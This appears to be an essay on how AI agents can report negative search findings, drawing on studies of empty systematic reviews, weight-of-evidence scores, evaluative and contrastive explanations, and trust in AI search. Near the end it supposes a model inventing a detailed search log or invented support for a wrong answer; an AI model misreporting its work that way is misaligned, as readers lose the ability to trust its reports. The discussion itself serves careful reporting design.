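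Many reviews leave out some of this. *A meta-review of transparency and reproducibility-related reporting practices in published meta-analyses* examined the searches in 99 meta-analyses of psychological treatments. It found that 94% gave their search terms and 64% gave the full search strategy, but only 37% reported everything needed to repeat the search. An AI agent has less excuse for such gaps, because software can copy its queries into the report.

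A review that finds no eligible studies closely resembles an agent's report of "no prior work". In *Empty Reviews*, Yaffe, Montgomery and colleagues (2012) counted 376 such reviews among the 4,320 in the database of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health care. One possible reason is that the reviewers' criteria were very strict, so weaker studies may well exist. But 88 of the empty reviews listed no studies as rejected, ongoing or awaiting assessment. Their readers can't tell whether the search found nothing relevant or the reviewers didn't list studies that nearly qualified. The University of Birmingham's *How empty are empty reviews?* warns that people may misread an empty review as showing that no evidence for a treatment exists.

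Researchers disagree about what to do with near misses. Yaffe and colleagues describe one group that wanted reviewers to discuss ineligible studies and another that thought drawing conclusions from them would bias the review. An agent can avoid most of this problem by listing each near miss with the reason for rejecting it, without drawing conclusions from it.

Reviews that use AI do not yet have an agreed standard. *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* proposed a 14-item checklist called PRISMA-trAIce. Speaking for the group that oversees the PRISMA standards, Moher, Page and colleagues declined to endorse it in *PRISMA-trAIce* (August 2026) because its developers had not followed the group's procedures. The group is preparing its own guidance. Under the existing PRISMA standard, reviewers who screen studies with a classifier should report its version, training and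 any validation, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*. For a negative claim, validation is the most important of these because it can show how many relevant studies the classifier misses.

### Scoring the evidence

A search report also leaves readers to work out how much the result should count. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, explain a classifier's output by giving each piece of evidence e a score for or against a hypothesis h, called its *weight of evidence*:

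woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not-h) ]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A positive score supports h, and a negative score counts against it. With natural logarithms, an absence with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 scores −2.3, and one with a ratio of 0.9 scores −0.1. Using logarithms means that people can add scores where they would otherwise have to multiply ratios:

log odds of h afterwards = log odds of h before + total weight of evidence

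The display shows the starting odds separately, so readers can see whether a diagnosis is unlikely because of this patient's findings or because the disease is rare.

When there are many possible answers, the method rules them out one group at a time and shows the evidence for each exclusion. In one example, it first explains why a patient's illness is probably viral rather than bacterial, and then why it is flu rather than another viral disease. If there are no natural groups, a program looks for a split that the evidence strongly supports and that divides the remaining answers roughly in half. Narrowing a thousand diagnoses to one would then take about ten steps.

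The scores have two weaknesses when the evidence is an absence. If the classifier doesn't calculate the probabilities they need, a second model estimates them from the classifier's outputs, and any mix-up between "absent" and "not measured" in the classifier's data carries over to the scores. The simplest version also treats all features as independent, so it overcounts overlapping searches. The complete formula avoids this by scoring each feature given those already counted.

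Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tried the method with ten people who build machine learning systems. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the participants used the scores to answer questions about a model that sorts news articles into six categories. Seven of the ten struggled with the starting probabilities during the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. In the main study, they could still answer questions that depended on those probabilities. Some participants confused a negative score with a negative feature value, and two answered incorrectly as a result.

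That mistake would be especially easy to make when a sign is absent. A bar labelled "fever" that points towards "against pneumonia" could mean that the patient has no fever, or that the patient has a fever and the classifier counts it against pneumonia. A label such as "no fever (measured)" would prevent the confusion.

### Evidence without a recommendation

An explanation can include good scores and still push readers towards one answer. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that people who see a recommendation tend to fixate on it or ignore it, and that explaining it often doesn't help. Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the person chooses a hypothesis and the system shows the evidence for and against it, usually without recommending an answer.

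Miller's prototype for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as worth considering. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the screen shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. The system also implies that the other four diagnoses are not worth considering, so a doctor should be able to see the evidence for that as well.

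Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists that suggests why evidence against a hypothesis is useful. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. Evaluative AI makes it easier to look for evidence against an idea, but it takes more effort to use. Miller recommends it for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider, and acknowledges that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations.

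*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. Another saw the weight of evidence for all three prices but no prediction. The model predicted the wrong price for half of the houses.

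| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Different answer from the model when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing the evidence for every price made people less likely to repeat the model's mistakes but more likely to reject its correct answers. Which effect is larger depends on the model's accuracy. If these percentages stayed the same with a model that was right 90% of the time, people would repeat its mistakes on 2 fewer houses in 100 but reject about 6 more correct answers. The two effects would be equal at an accuracy of about 76%. This is only a rough guide, because people might adjust to a more accurate model, but it suggests that withholding a recommendation is most useful when the model is often wrong.

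An explanation also doesn't help if its evidence is misleading. For one expensive house, the display showed strong evidence against "high" and only positive evidence for "medium", and all the participants chose "medium". A one-sided list of missing signs could cause the same error.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each. The AI support was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to answer "present". People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people who had no AI support, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

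Benk and Miller call this change a hidden bias, but it is less clear whether it is harmful. On their scale, zero is neutral and higher values mean a stronger tendency to answer "absent". The estimated starting point was 1.16, and the recommendations lowered it by between 0.19 and 0.34. So people already leaned heavily towards "absent", and the recommendations moved them slightly closer to neutral. That could be an improvement where missing something is worse than a false alarm, as in a search for a break-in.

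### Answering the reader's question

Contrastive explanations are shorter because they leave out whatever doesn't bear on the alternative the reader has in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) generates them for agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, one of which is that Ann, a colleague who could have supplied coffee, was not in her office. If someone asks why the agent took its own card and not a colleague's, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and the agent preferred to use it. The shorter explanation omits Ann's absence because it explains only why the agent chose the kitchen.

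Winikoff tested such explanations with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed the answers of 104 people. Readers significantly preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios and the full one in two others. Those who saw contrastive explanations reported more trust than those who saw full ones. On a five-point scale, the median ratings were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the robot or drone had acted correctly than people who had read none.

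The contrastive version may have failed in one scenario because it explained why the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and so left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. Readers who had never thought of tossing it may have wanted that fact. To avoid the same problem, an agent that reports an absence should ask which alternative the reader has in mind, or state the one it has assumed.

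Winikoff calls the system trustworthy, so higher trust in it was appropriate. But the experiment doesn't show whether contrastive explanations also improve readers' judgment, for example by helping them notice a mistake.

### Arguments for both answers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) does measure this. The researchers divided 80 people into five groups of 16, and each person judged whether 20 difficult claims were true. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, wrote the explanations from Wikipedia passages and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. One group saw contrastive explanations, which put an argument that the claim is true next to an argument that it is false.

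| What people saw | Accuracy when the ordinary explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Ordinary explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ordinary explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who saw a wrong explanation were less accurate than people who had no help. Showing arguments for both answers largely prevented this, but it made people less accurate when the ordinary explanation was right. At ChatGPT's error rate, overall accuracy works out at roughly 69% with arguments for both answers, 74% with the ordinary explanation, and 73% with the passages. People took about one minute per claim with the ordinary explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

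Microsoft's *Contrastive explanations* uses this study as an example of how to make an AI system's reliability clearer, and warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire. Its sample claim is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The claim is true, but the argument against it relies on proposals for future missions as proof that other spacecraft have already been there. If a model has to argue for both answers, it may invent support for the wrong one. A model explaining an absence should therefore be free to report that it found no good evidence for a rival hypothesis.

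One participant in the study was shown the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. ChatGPT listed nine tours and explained that the passages gave no information about any others, so the claim was not supported. The participant read this and the passages, found nothing about eleven tours, and still answered "true". ChatGPT didn't say whether its list was complete, which a reader would need to know to reject the claim. Across the study, the search failed to retrieve all the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, and ChatGPT's accuracy on those was 67.6%, compared with 80.4% on the rest.

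### Do stated limits change what readers believe?

No study seems to have directly tested whether telling people what a search covered changes how much they rely on its result. The closest experiments are about sources and confidence.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to check eight claims with the help of an AI system. For each claim, participants could either use the system's verdict or ask for more research. Two evidence documents were available in the same window, and some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. Participants rated the evidence as the most useful information whichever explanation they saw. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which gives more detailed results for a study with the same design and number of people, reports that 64% opened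 both documents for every claim and only three people opened none. Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones.

In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time. The tasks differed, but it seems sensible to put the log excerpt or list of rejected studies next to a negative finding rather than on another website.

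*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 people in the United States saw search answers. Adding references increased trust by about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Colouring the text to show the system's confidence reduced trust, whether that confidence was high or low. If readers respond the same way to statements about a search's coverage, even saying that the search was complete could make them trust it less. An experiment could test this by showing people the same negative finding from a complete or partial search, with and without a statement of its coverage. A useful statement would reduce reliance on the partial search without reducing reliance on the complete one.

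### Which absences to report, and how firmly

A list of every missing sign would make the important ones hard to find. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest showing only evidence with a score beyond a threshold. Their rule of thumb is 2, which with natural logarithms means changing the odds by a factor of at least 7.4. But many absences can each fall below this threshold and still add up to strong evidence. The threshold also doesn't account for how much is at stake.

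A better rule is to report an absence, or a group of absences, if the recommended action would change without it. The explanation should also mention any unchecked sign that would change the action if found. Everything else can go in a list that the reader can open.

Suppose the company resets any account with more than a 5% chance of a break-in. If the sign-in log were complete, finding no unfamiliar device would lower the chance from 20% to 2.4%, so the explanation has to include it. Finding no strange messages in the sent folder might then lower it to 2.2%, which wouldn't change the decision, so the agent can leave that out. If nobody has scanned the employee's laptop for malware, the explanation should mention that, because finding malware would lead the company to act.

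A more serious objection is that a model can invent a detailed search as easily as a simple "no evidence". Li and Aral's results with invented references suggest that many readers wouldn't notice. The software that runs the search should therefore fill in the times, queries and counts from its log, and the model should write only the interpretation. If no log entry supports a negative finding, the explanation should list that sign as "not checked". Asking the model to fill in the details is less reliable, and the certificates in CROWN-QA made one of the three models less accurate.

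Too many caveats can also hide a justified "no". If every negative finding ends with "but something may have been missed", readers can't distinguish a full check of a complete register from a glance at one page of search results. A caveat should name a specific gap that could change the decision, so "Garcia is not in the approvals register, which is complete and which the agent checked in full" doesn't need one. If the agent looked only at the first 50 results from one search engine, the explanation should add that limit to "The agent found no earlier study".
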